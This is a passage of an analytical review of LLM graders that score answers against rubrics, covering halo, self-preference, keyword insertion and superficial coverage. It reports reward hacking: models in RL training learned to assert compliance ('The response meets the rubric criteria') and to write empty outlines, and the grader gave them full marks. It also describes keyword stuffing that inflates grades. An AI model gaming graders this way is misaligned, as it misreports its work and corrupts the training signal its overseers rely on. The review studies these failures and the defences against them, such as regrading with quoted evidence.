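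The experiment depends on what counts as a reversal. The criterion "States that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons" could be reversed as "States that the tilt does not cause the seasons", but an answer that never mentions the tilt meets neither version. If the reversal is instead "Does not state that the tilt causes the seasons", every answer meets exactly one version. Either reversal could pass a manual check for opposite meaning. The grader may therefore have been right in some of the cases where it rejected both versions, and the inconsistency rates that Bagaria and colleagues report (83.2% and 67.8%) probably overstate how often it was wrong. The models also ran at temperature 1.0, so some verdicts would have changed on a rerun with the same criterion.

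A companion experiment avoids the problem of wording by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the response. For each of 500 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one response to meet it and one to violate it, again with a manual check. In the 493 usable pairs, Qwen got both verdicts right 37.7% of the time and both wrong 17.8% of the time. In the remaining pairs, it gave the same verdict twice. It marked the criterion as met for 59% of the responses meant to meet it and 40% of those meant to violate it, so the response evidently affects its verdict, but it often gives false credit. Mistral-7B is also a small model, so some of its responses may not have done what the prompt asked.

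Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict Qwen's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. The classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 80–88% on criteria held back from training, where guessing would give 50%. They take this as a sign that the wording itself carries a signal. But some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most answers will fail a criterion that demands an exact dose, whoever the grader is, so a classifier can predict the verdict even if the grader read the answer carefully.

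In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu altered responses on two rubric-based benchmarks, HealthBench and WildBench, by negating content, deleting it at random, or adding irrelevant material. Scores fell sharply under negation, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by 25%.

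Scores fall when sentences in an answer are negated, which shows that the graders respond to what the answer means. It doesn't show that they apply each criterion separately, because a grader working from a general impression would also mark a garbled answer down. A test of separate grading would need to check whether the verdicts changed only on the criteria that the negated sentences concerned. The graders may respond weakly to padding because the rubric has no criterion against irrelevant text, which would be a limitation of the rubric rather than of the graders.

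### The halo effect

In the halo effect, a rater's general impression influences every separate rating. An LLM grader with this bias would give a fluent or confident answer credit on criteria unrelated to fluency or confidence.

This matters for manipulation because a grader with a strong halo has the weaknesses of a holistic grader, even if it reports a verdict for each criterion. Suppose the superficial answer about the seasons in the worked example reads so well that a rubric-guided grader mistakes it for a good answer and gives it 20/20. A holistic grader that made the same mistake would give it 10/10. The errors are similar in size, but the rubric-guided grade comes with five verdicts that look like independent checks, so an auditor who sees them agree might trust the score more.

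Halo is hard to measure because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once, so high correlations between criteria can come from the answers as well as from the grader. This complicates the best-known result on the subject, from *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025). The study used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a grader compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. Each of four graders rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style separately and gave an overall verdict, all in one call. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93. The researchers call this factor collapse, since five supposedly distinct ratings carry little more information than one.

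A correlation of 0.93 between safety and conciseness is hard to explain by quality alone, because a long answer can be perfectly safe. A single general impression doesn't explain all of the results either. If it determined every rating, the five criteria should predict the overall verdict almost perfectly, but in a regression by Feuer and colleagues they left 26% of the variance in that verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning, and about 90% for the same model without it. The correlation may still be high because noise in single judgements cancels out over many questions, so two criteria can rank models almost identically even when individual verdicts are erratic.

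Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate halo from real quality. Twelve graders scored 977 Brazilian school essays on the five competencies of the national exam, ENEM. Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the competency's difficulty. He then measured how strongly the prediction errors on different competencies correlated. If a grader who scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar also tends to score it higher than predicted on argument, the errors correlate positively.

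The correlation between leftover errors averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The correlations between raw scores were much higher, at 0.48 to 0.79, so most of the apparent halo seems to reflect real differences between essays.

Trained human raters show halo too. When Sunkavalli had LLM graders score the same English essays on the same traits as human raters, the LLM graders showed less halo. On one set of essays the median LLM grader had a halo of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. In an earlier comparison the LLM graders had appeared to show at least as much halo as human raters, but the two groups had scored different essays with different rubrics. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved because the human values changed a lot with the calibration,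 from 0.00–0.26 in one analysis to 0.36–0.59 in another.

### One criterion per call

If halo arises because a grader produces all its verdicts together, producing them in separate calls should reduce it. Sunkavalli tested this with six cheaper graders. Halo fell for five of them, and the median dropped from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls should also make errors less correlated, which would let a long rubric average out more noise. Some halo remains, probably because a grader still sees the whole answer in every call, so the answer's other qualities can still affect each verdict.

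Feuer and colleagues also tried rating one criterion at a time. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. They conclude that the failures they found don't come from asking for all the ratings at once. But the ranking could stay the same even if the ratings for each answer had become more distinct, so the test is only partly informative.

Less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate verdicts. The largest direct comparison is in the decision-model study by Rao and Callison-Burch, who gave three LLM graders 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from nine sets of human-labelled texts. Each grader judged the pairs once with a separate call per criterion and once with a single call for the whole rubric, using identically worded criteria. The table shows how accuracy changed with the whole-rubric call, in percentage points, and how many verdicts changed.

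| Grader | Accuracy change, all nine sets | Accuracy change without ELLIPSE | Verdicts that differ between the two methods | Verdicts that differ when the whole-rubric call is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 | −0.5 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 | −0.7 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | +1.2 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Switching methods changed more verdicts than repeating the same call did, by 9.5 points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek on the answers that had a repeat. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could explain part of the difference. But the changed verdicts were about as likely to become wrong as right. Of the 27 comparisons (three graders on nine sets), 16 showed equivalent accuracy within five points, and only four showed a statistically clear difference, two favoring each method.

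The whole-rubric method produced clear gains only on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, where Luna gained 5.9 points and Gemini 6.1. Even there, Luna's accuracy rose from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. The clear losses were Luna's 5.3 points on LFQA, a set of long answers to everyday questions, and Gemini's 4.5 points on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies.

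Comparing graders with human labels may also hide a benefit of separate calls. If the people who rated the essays had a halo, a grader with a similar halo would match their scores better. The human scores for Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays had a halo of 0.48, which was higher than the halo of eleven of the twelve LLM graders. Agreement with such scores is a poor test of whether a grader applied the criterion it was given.

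Grading each criterion in a separate call took Rao and Callison-Burch 4.9 times as many requests, but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini. This is mostly because a grader has to write a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way. Separate calls probably reduce halo, but they haven't reliably made verdicts more accurate. Neither study used manipulated answers, so it is still unknown whether separate calls make a grade harder to inflate.

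### Self-preference

LLM graders tend to favour their own answers and those of related models. This self-preference should disappear when a criterion leaves no room for taste. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with twelve models that both wrote and graded responses. Some criteria came from IFEval, whose instructions (such as "no commas") a program can check. Others came from LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is a test that code must pass.

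The self-preference ratio uses only criteria that an answer objectively failed. It is the rate at which a grader marks these criteria as met in its own answers, divided by the rate at which it does so in answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, so a grader that is equally lenient with all models also gets a 1.

On IFEval the ratio was above 1 for eleven of the twelve graders, but the excess was statistically significant for only two. The effect was clearer on LiveCodeBench, where the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high overall accuracy doesn't rule out a strong bias on particular answers.

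Part of this could arise because strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed at about 14 in the two hardest groups, but GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of its original figure. A model may also give false credit without favouritism, because it misreads a problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it grades it. The false credit is the same in either case, and a more precise criterion wouldn't remove it.

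Self-preference on IFEval depended partly on the format of the grade. It was much stronger when graders chose between two answers than when they judged criteria. Graders that read all the criteria and reported the fraction met showed about as much self-preference as graders that gave a verdict on each criterion. Judging one criterion per call produced slightly more self-preference than judging them all at once. The comparison left out GPT-5 and the Claude models because of cost. Graders saw the same criteria in every format, so these results don't compare grading with and without a rubric.

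HealthBench's criteria leave more to judgement. After an adjustment for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own responses on HealthBench about 4 points out of 100 higher than a majority of five other graders did. Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. The Llama models showed no such preference for their own responses.

### Stronger graders

The reversal experiment used a model with seven billion parameters, and none of these studies repeated it with a leading model. The closest evidence comes from *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which kept the answers fixed and replaced the rubric. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 graded 72 security reports on synthetic cloud systems. The researchers had planted the flaws in those systems, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if the grader answered yes to every check.

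The three graders passed 96–100% of the correct reports when given six hand-written checks per system, but only 0–4% of the same reports when given twelve checks written by Opus. Most of the failures came from checks for things the task didn't require, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. All three graders passed these reports when they had no rubric, so a grader going by general impression would have passed them here too. The graders were evidently enforcing the checks they were given, even when the checks were unreasonable.

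The verdicts in this study depended almost entirely on the rubric, since changing the grader moved the pass rate by only a few points. But Sunkavalli found that essay graders with the same rubric differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 in average severity. The type of criterion probably explains the difference, because checking for a named finding leaves much less room for judgement than marking argument from 0 to 200. When Asgari and colleagues replaced the checks with a general scale from 1 to 5 and required a 5 to pass, their graders diverged too. Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

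Asgari and colleagues also use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. When several checks fail the same report, each gets an equal share of the responsibility. This identifies the useful checks, but it takes the grader's answers as given, so it can't show whether the grader applied the check it was answering. The evidence on that question comes from swapping the rubrics, and is limited to three models from one company and, for the largest effect, one synthetic task with 24 correct reports.

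Other work suggests that larger models also have this problem to some extent. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) renumbered the levels of rating scales but kept their descriptions, so the best level might have the lowest number. A grader that followed the descriptions would choose the same level as before. The study compared the resulting changes with those from repeating the original prompt, a control that the reversal experiment lacked. Across 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, renumbering affected every grader to some degree, and GPT-4o-mini had the largest loss of agreement on three benchmarks. These results concern numbered scales, and a yes/no verdict has no direction to confuse in the same way.

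The insensitivity in the reversal experiment therefore seems to be at least partly a weakness of small graders. This matters because training runs often use cheap graders for their thousands of verdicts. Stronger graders follow specific checks much more closely, but their scores then depend heavily on which checks the list contains. Without a rubric, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a planted finding. It caught 52% of all flawed reports with two of the hand-written checks, 74% with four, and 100% with all six.

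## Keyword insertion and claims of compliance

A grader that enforces specific checks can still accept the wrong evidence for them. Two manipulations exploit this with almost no effort. One is keyword insertion, like the string of terms in the worked example. The other is a claim of compliance, a statement that the answer meets its requirements, such as "This answer explains how the tilt changes the angle of the sunlight and the length of the day". Unlike a planted instruction to award full marks, such a claim only describes the answer.

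### How a matching string wins a verdict

For the criterion "Explains that the tilt changes both the angle of the sunlight and the length of the day", a criterion-by-criterion grader has to find the relevant part of the answer and then decide whether it explains anything. The keyword string passes the first step because it contains all the terms. Whether it passes the second depends on how carefully the grader reads, and some prompts don't require the grader to explain its verdict. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with a grader that returned only true or false for each criterion. Once the verdict is "met", the formula adds five points. No later step checks whether the answer makes sense as a whole, unless the rubric has a criterion for that.

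A claim of compliance can match a criterion's wording more closely than an honest answer does. The honest answer about the seasons mentions "steeper sunlight and longer days", and the grader has to infer that this covers the criterion, while the claim repeats the criterion almost word for word, including the verb "explains". The grading prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) tries to keep the grader from underrating honest paraphrases and overrating empty claims. It tells the grader to score concepts rather than exact terms, and to give no credit where the grader would have to fill gaps in the answer.

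A holistic grader may reject the keyword string outright or reward it, since technical vocabulary can make a weak answer look expert. A sentence calling the answer complete and well organised gives the grader a ready-made judgement of the qualities it is rating. If the keyword string earns credit only on the sunlight criterion, a rubric-guided grade rises by 5/20, whereas a holistic grader misled by it could raise the whole grade.

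*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the case for rubrics with a restaurant review that must use the word "delicious" at least five times. A program that counts the word accepts meaningless repetition, whereas a rubric can also require coherence and real information. But the example compares a rubric only with a word counter, and a holistic LLM grader would presumably reject the repetition too.

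### Query words and relevance labels

Most measurements of keyword insertion come from research on search engines, where graders label how relevant a passage is to a query, usually from 0 to 3. Most of these grades are holistic. The inserted terms come from the query, which the grader sees anyway, so the results provide little evidence about inserting terms from a rubric.

In *LLMs Can Be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2024), Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues inserted queries or separate query words into passages of random words. GPT-4 mislabelled more of these passages as relevant than it did without the insertions.

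Later studies disagree about how serious this is. Tamber and Lin (*Illusions of Relevance*, 2025) used a grading prompt from that earlier work with a newer model, GPT-4o, and with the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted the query or its keywords up to three times at the start of unrelated or scrambled passages. GPT-4o gave at most 1.0% of these passages a label of 2 or higher, and Llama at most 2.9%.

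Both graders were much more tolerant of the reverse manipulation, in which an unrelated sentence is added to a relevant passage. GPT-4o gave 97.9% of those passages a label of 2 or higher. Tamber and Lin count this as a successful attack because it would put an advertisement or something more harmful at the top of the search results. But the passage still contains the relevant text, so a high label is at least partly justified.

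Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated the effect of a query's words from the effect of its meaning. They took passages that both people and the grader had labelled as not relevant, and added one of three sentences to the start of each. For the query "do goldfish grow", one sentence answered the question without using its words, one listed "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping, and one repeated the query.

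The four small graders differed sharply. Gemma 3 4B gave most passages the top label once they contained the full query. It therefore rated them higher than passages that answered the query in other words, which rarely received that label from graders. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B were largely unaffected by the repeated query, and Qwen3 mostly kept its label at 0 when only the separate query terms were added to the passage.

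Inserting keywords can also raise the grades that larger open models give. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) inserted queries into passages from a standard search test collection and measured how often the grader's label was higher than the human one. With English queries, this rate rose from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. Queries translated into each of the seven other languages tested also raised the rate. The starting rates here come from the paper's table of results, but its text gives 19% and 23%, so the increases could be about three points larger.

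The choice of passages may explain part of the disagreement with Tamber and Lin, whose passages had nothing to do with the query. Vo and colleagues' graders overrated more than a fifth of the passages even before any insertion, which suggests that many were already close to the topic. Repeating the query could be enough to get a borderline passage graded as relevant, but not an irrelevant one. If so, inserting keywords would help mediocre answers more than answers with no relevant content.

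Query words are also hard to filter out. Vo and colleagues tested a defence in which an LLM removed injected text before grading, but it generally did not treat query words as an attack and sometimes deleted legitimate content. A version designed specifically to detect inserted queries caught nearly all direct copies but missed some reworded ones.

### Comparisons with and without a rubric

Vo and colleagues tested both formats. Under their holistic prompt, the grader gives one relevance label. Under the other, taken from *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025), it scores exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit separately before combining them. The paper by Vo and colleagues reports that insertion raised the error rate under both prompts, but it doesn't give separate results for each, so the field still lacks a paired test of the two formats. Inserted query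 words seem most likely to raise the topicality score, and should have more difficulty raising the coverage score.

The nearest published comparison is *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with 1,056 pairs of responses, one better than the other, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the worse one to raise its rubric score without fixing its faults. For factual questions, for example, the prompt asked for one or two correct but trivial facts, some filler sentences, extra transition words, and two or three academic synonyms. Six graders then scored the responses with and without the rubric. A pair counted as correctly graded if the better response scored more than half a point higher.

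| Grader | Accuracy without rubric (%), before → after rewriting | Accuracy with rubric (%), before → after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.1 → 65.0 | 66.9 → 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2 → 67.2 | 69.8 → 66.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5 → 63.6 | 70.8 → 63.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.6 → 68.7 | 70.3 → 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 → 71.5 | 72.7 → 69.3 |
| o4-mini | 73.6 → 71.3 | 74.2 → 71.1 |

The rubric raised accuracy for five of the six graders on the original responses but lowered it for all six on the rewritten ones, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. Rewriting the responses lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points with the rubric, about twice the 1.9-point drop without it.

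The effect is still small, and the average probably overstates the damage on ordinary questions because Li and colleagues drew more pairs from the subject areas where a pilot had shown the largest effects. The six graders scored the same pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate experiments would be. The rewriting model also worked from the rubric, so the attack was aimed at the rubric-guided grader. Because the rewrites mix academic vocabulary with filler and trivial facts, nobody can tell how much the vocabulary contributed.

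The study also compares grading with and without a rubric, not separate verdicts with one overall grade. Asgari and colleagues, whose security reports came up in the previous section, tested the second comparison. They gave graders the same six hand-written checks as a yes/no list, as one paragraph to read holistically, and as items to score from 1 to 5. Graders passed 95.8%, 97.9% and 95.8% of the correct reports, respectively, and caught every flawed one with all three versions. The form of the grade therefore made little difference when the rubric's content stayed the same. But the flaws were wrong or missing findings, and none of the reports had keywords added to pass a check.

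### One word in place of the answer

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested cruder manipulations with Qwen2.5-72B as the grader. They used SciEntsBank, a set of school science questions with students' short answers. In one experiment they altered the students' answers, and in another they replaced every answer with the same fixed text.

| Change to the answer | Effect on grading |
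|---|---|
| Paraphrase, added hyphens or odd characters | Accuracy about the same or slightly higher |
| Typing errors, scanning errors, filler words | Accuracy fell |
| Synonyms | Accuracy fell the most |
| Replaced by the word "solution" | 4.6% marked correct, 5% partially correct |
| Replaced by praise of the answer's own quality | 95.2% rejected |
| Replaced by "I don't know", an order to the grader, or a fake score | More than 90% rejected |

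The automatic synonym substitutions often changed the meaning of a response, so the result for synonyms is weaker evidence than it seems that the grader depends on exact words. In one example, "The motor will go on" became "The alarm will go off", and the grader correctly rejected it. In another, the substitution left an almost unreadable sentence, and the grader incorrectly reported that the student had named quartz, a word that wasn't in the response. These examples don't show how the grader treats a good synonym, though the result for paraphrases is reassuring.

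The word "solution" earned false credit 9.6% of the time, about twice as often as the praise. The word fits many science questions, and the grader sometimes supplied the missing explanation itself. For a question about two cups of liquid, the grader wrote that the student had correctly explained why their masses would be equal, although the student's entire answer was "solution". The explanation came from the reference answer in the prompt. A detailed criterion might give a grader similar material, since it also describes what a good answer would contain.

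The praise failed for a different reason. In 3.2% of all cases, according to Deng and colleagues, the grader noticed that the text didn't answer the question but took it for the student's comment on the work and gave partial credit. They don't explain another 1.6% of cases.

Deng and colleagues conclude that rubric-conditioned prompting is a surprisingly strong defence. The experiment can't support this because every prompt contained the same kind of guidance, so there was no comparison without it. The guidance was also less detailed than the paper's title suggests. The prompts in its appendix contain the question, a reference answer and labels such as "correct" and "contradictory", but no criteria specific to the question. In this report's terms, this is holistic grading with a reference answer. The results show that such a grader usually rejects a fixed string, but not how it grades a real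 but weak answer to which someone has added the right terms.

### Claims of compliance in training

A model can find these manipulations during training without anyone designing them. Wang and colleagues had a smaller model imitate answers that a larger teacher model, given the rubric, had written to maximise the score. They then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning on RubricHub Science, a set of scientific and technical questions. Qwen3-32B, one of the models that Vo and colleagues fooled with query words, graded all the criteria in one call.

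As training went on, the model increasingly described its answer within the answer itself. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution (a formula for how likely a physical system is to be in each of its states) under a spacing constraint, it wrote that it had presented the count of arrangements and derived the distribution. It also wrote that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave full marks, although the required derivation was missing. A differently trained model's answer to the same question included formulas and scored 0.648.

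After 600 steps, a search for key phrases flagged 75.2% of the answers as containing such claims. In 41.2% of the groups of eight answers to one question, all eight received full credit. The training algorithm learns from differences within a group, so in those groups the rubric score provided no signal favoring a real derivation over a claim of one. Only other terms, such as a length penalty, could still separate the answers.

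The claims of compliance probably began with the teacher. Its prompt told it not to mention the rubric, but Wang and colleagues suggest that some of its answers still contained such claims alongside real content. The smaller model could have learned to imitate these, and the grader then rewarded them. The run that produced the answer with formulas used the teacher's word-by-word probabilities instead of its finished answers. Only 1.7% of the answers from that run were flagged, even though the grader was the same. A grader that accepts claims is evidently not enough to produce them if the model rarely makes them to begin with.

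In a further run, Wang and colleagues asked the teacher for a complete answer instead of the highest score, and the trained model learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, but did neither. The grader gave the outline 30 out of 30, although, like the claims of compliance, it named everything the criteria required without supplying any of it.

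Neither run had a holistic grader, so the study shows that a criterion-by-criterion grader can reward empty claims on a large scale, but not whether grading each response as a whole would have been safer. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models also wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool rubric-based graders. The researchers in that work added criteria to the rubric to counter such tricks.

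### Regrading with quoted evidence

To find out how much of the reward was undeserved, Wang and colleagues regraded the flagged answers with the same Qwen3-32B model. They prompted it to give no credit for merely claiming to be correct or compliant, and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

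| Stage | Mean score of 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original grade | 0.8297 |
| After regrading, before the check on quotations | 0.4224 |
| After the check on quotations | 0.4040 |

The mean fell by half, even though a quarter of the answers kept their original scores. The model that had accepted the claims could therefore reject many of them when told to look for the content. About 96% of the drop came before the check on quotations, but quotations may still have contributed, because the grader already had to supply them in the first stage. Wang and colleagues introduced the warning and the demand for quotations together, so the separate effects are unknown. In the run that produced outlines, a similar regrading cut the mean from 0.677 to 0.362.

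Some of the drop could come from a stricter grader denying answers credit they deserved. The other training run does not rule this out. Its mean barely moved, from 0.894 to 0.889, but only flagged answers were regraded, and that run had very few of them. On these figures, its regraded answers lost roughly 0.3 each on average. A proper control would apply the stricter prompt to honest answers that make no claims.

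The size of the drop also depends on the sample. On questions held back from training, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer with a similar warning. Models trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning scored 0.682 and 0.815, depending on their size, compared with 0.404 in the regrading. The questions and the grader were different, and the answers may come from a different point in training, so 0.404 shouldn't be taken as typical of this kind of training.

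The GPT-4o-mini prompt goes further than the first one and asks for two verdicts on each criterion, one that an ordinary grader would give and one that excludes shortcuts such as keyword stuffing and copied criteria. A script then checks that each of the grader's quotations appears exactly in the cited line. This check would catch the mistake over the word "solution", where the grader credited an explanation it could not have quoted.

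The script can't check everything, however. The grader doesn't have to quote anything when it judges properties of the whole answer, such as its organisation, although a program could count the words in an answer that claims to have 7,000. Inserted keywords would also pass the script's check, because the grader can quote them exactly. For the string about the seasons, the grader could quote "axial tilt", but it would still have to decide whether those two words explain anything.

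## Superficial coverage of criteria

An answer covers a criterion superficially when it makes relevant statements but omits something the criterion requires. A grader can reject a string of keywords simply because it makes no statements, but that test doesn't catch superficial coverage, since the answer may be coherent, on topic and true.

Superficial coverage also differs from brevity. The 14-word sentence "The tilt changes the height of the Sun and the length of the day" supplies both points in the criterion about sunlight, while a paragraph about the Sun's height would supply only one. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, proposes testing a grader on edited versions of the same answer. The grader must give the same score to a paraphrase that keeps the legal content, and it must remove the credit for a decisive reason when an edit deletes that reason. If both edits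 shorten the answer by the same amount, a grader that merely prefers longer answers will fail the test.

### A point implied but not stated

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One criterion is "States that combining the two drugs raises the risk of bleeding". The answer reads, "Avoid ibuprofen. Paracetamol is usually the safer choice. See a doctor promptly if you notice black stools or unusual bruising."

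Black stools and bruising are signs of bleeding, so a doctor would see the reason for the advice, but the patient might not. The answer fails the criterion if the criterion is meant to ensure that the patient understands the risk, but arguably passes if it is meant only to ensure that the advice is safe.

Studies score such cases differently. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI-written search summaries against HealthBench's physician-written criteria and accepted paraphrase, implication or partial coverage as meeting a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues count it as false credit when a grader credits a point it had to infer. The warfarin answer's score could therefore be correct under the first rule and inflated under the second.

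Human labels don't always settle whether a response meets a criterion. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), 94.1% of the human-labeled cases in that benchmark had exactly two physician graders, so most disagreements are ties. A rubric can instead specify in advance what counts as meeting a criterion. In *Beyond Fluency*, a benchmark of Saudi dialect by Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026), each criterion has a field for whether an answer must state the point or may imply it.

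### The training runs

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the largest study of superficial coverage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, using the same training settings in all four runs. The model was given only the prompts, so it had to learn from the scores what kind of answer the graders would credit.

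They chose the two graders by testing candidates on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject. They compared each candidate's verdicts with the majority verdict of the reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The table shows the results for four of the candidates, as percentages of all verdicts.

| Grader | Agreement, medical | False credit, medical | Agreement, science | False credit, science |
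|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 5.0 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

False credits make up a larger share of the credits a grader gives than this table suggests, because the untrained model failed most criteria. The panel credited that model with about 29% of the medical rubric weight, which implies that roughly a third of the medical credits GPT-4o-mini gave before any training were false. Evidently, the model produced answers that a weak grader would overrate even without training.

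Weak graders remain common in training because they are cheap. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) compared juries of small and leading models on identical criteria and found that their majority verdicts agreed about 84% of the time. In the small-model juries, one juror in five dissented on 32.4% of verdicts, compared with 17.8% in the juries of leading models.

### The exploitation rate

To track false credit during training, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of each new gain the panel rejected. Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 held-out prompts in its subject. For criterion k, let N_k be 1 if the training grader credits it now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. Let J_k be 1 if all three panel members reject it, and 0 otherwise. With w_k as the criterion's weight,

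exploitation rate = Σ w_k·N_k·J_k ÷ Σ w_k·N_k

The sums run over all criteria for all 300 prompts. The rate is 0 if each new credit is accepted by at least one panel member, and 1 if the panel unanimously rejects them all.

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

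Under the weak grader, most of the new credit late in training was false. But the rate of false credit can rise because real gains slow, even if the model doesn't gain false credits any faster. Suppose 33 equally weighted criteria gain credit early in training and the panel rejects 13 of them, which gives a rate of 39%. If real gains later fall from 20 to 7 while false credits stay at 13, the rate rises to 65%.

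The rate can also include noise. The model writes a new answer at each check, so a criterion can lose credit and regain it later without any lasting change in the model. If the grader's verdicts vary at random, some of the regained credits will be false.

The reward scores are therefore also needed. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising through training, while the panel's scores for the same medical answers rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then fell to 0.360 by step 450. In science, the panel's scores rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and ended at 0.353. The widening gap shows that GPT-4o-mini was giving more false credit, although the model also improved early on and kept most of that improvement.

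HealthBench provides a partly independent check, since physicians wrote its rubrics and a different grader, GPT-4.1, scored the responses. On 1,000 of its conversations, the model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. These scores imply that it lost about 19% of its gain, though the paper's text gives 25%. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450.

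Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration with only one random seed, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. They did repeat the medical run with the weak grader on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In both, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel but still collected false credit.

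### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because the panel must be unanimous. This holds only if unanimous rejections are nearly always right. On the medical answers that experts had labelled, the strong training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, with a macro-F1 of 80.2 against their 79.7 to 80.9. The panel rejects 15–21% of this grader's new medical credits, and some of those rejections may be wrong.

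The contrast with the weak grader is better supported. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on the same medical labels and 74.5 on the science labels, where GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.1. But the experts labelled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the panel may be less accurate on answers from a model trained against a grader.

A unanimous panel can also be wrong. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an LLM rewrote unclear parts of rubrics without using human labels. This increased agreement among LLM graders but not their agreement with people. Three models can likewise agree because they all read a criterion more strictly or more leniently than its author meant it.

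### The types of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs and sorted them into three types, each with two subtypes. They published descriptions of the failures but no answers from the runs, so this table uses invented examples based on the warfarin question.

| Type and subtype | Share of false credits | Criterion | What the answer offers |
|---|---|---|---|
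| Part of a compound criterion: one part missing | 32.9% | Advises against ibuprofen and suggests asking a pharmacist | "Avoid ibuprofen." |
| Part of a compound criterion: too few items | 3.1% | Lists at least three signs of bleeding | "Look out for black stools and unusual bruising." |
| Implied content: the grader infers the claim | 17.9% | States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | "See a doctor if you notice black stools." |
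| Implied content: support missing | 16.6% | Explains why paracetamol is usually safer | "Paracetamol is usually the safer choice." |
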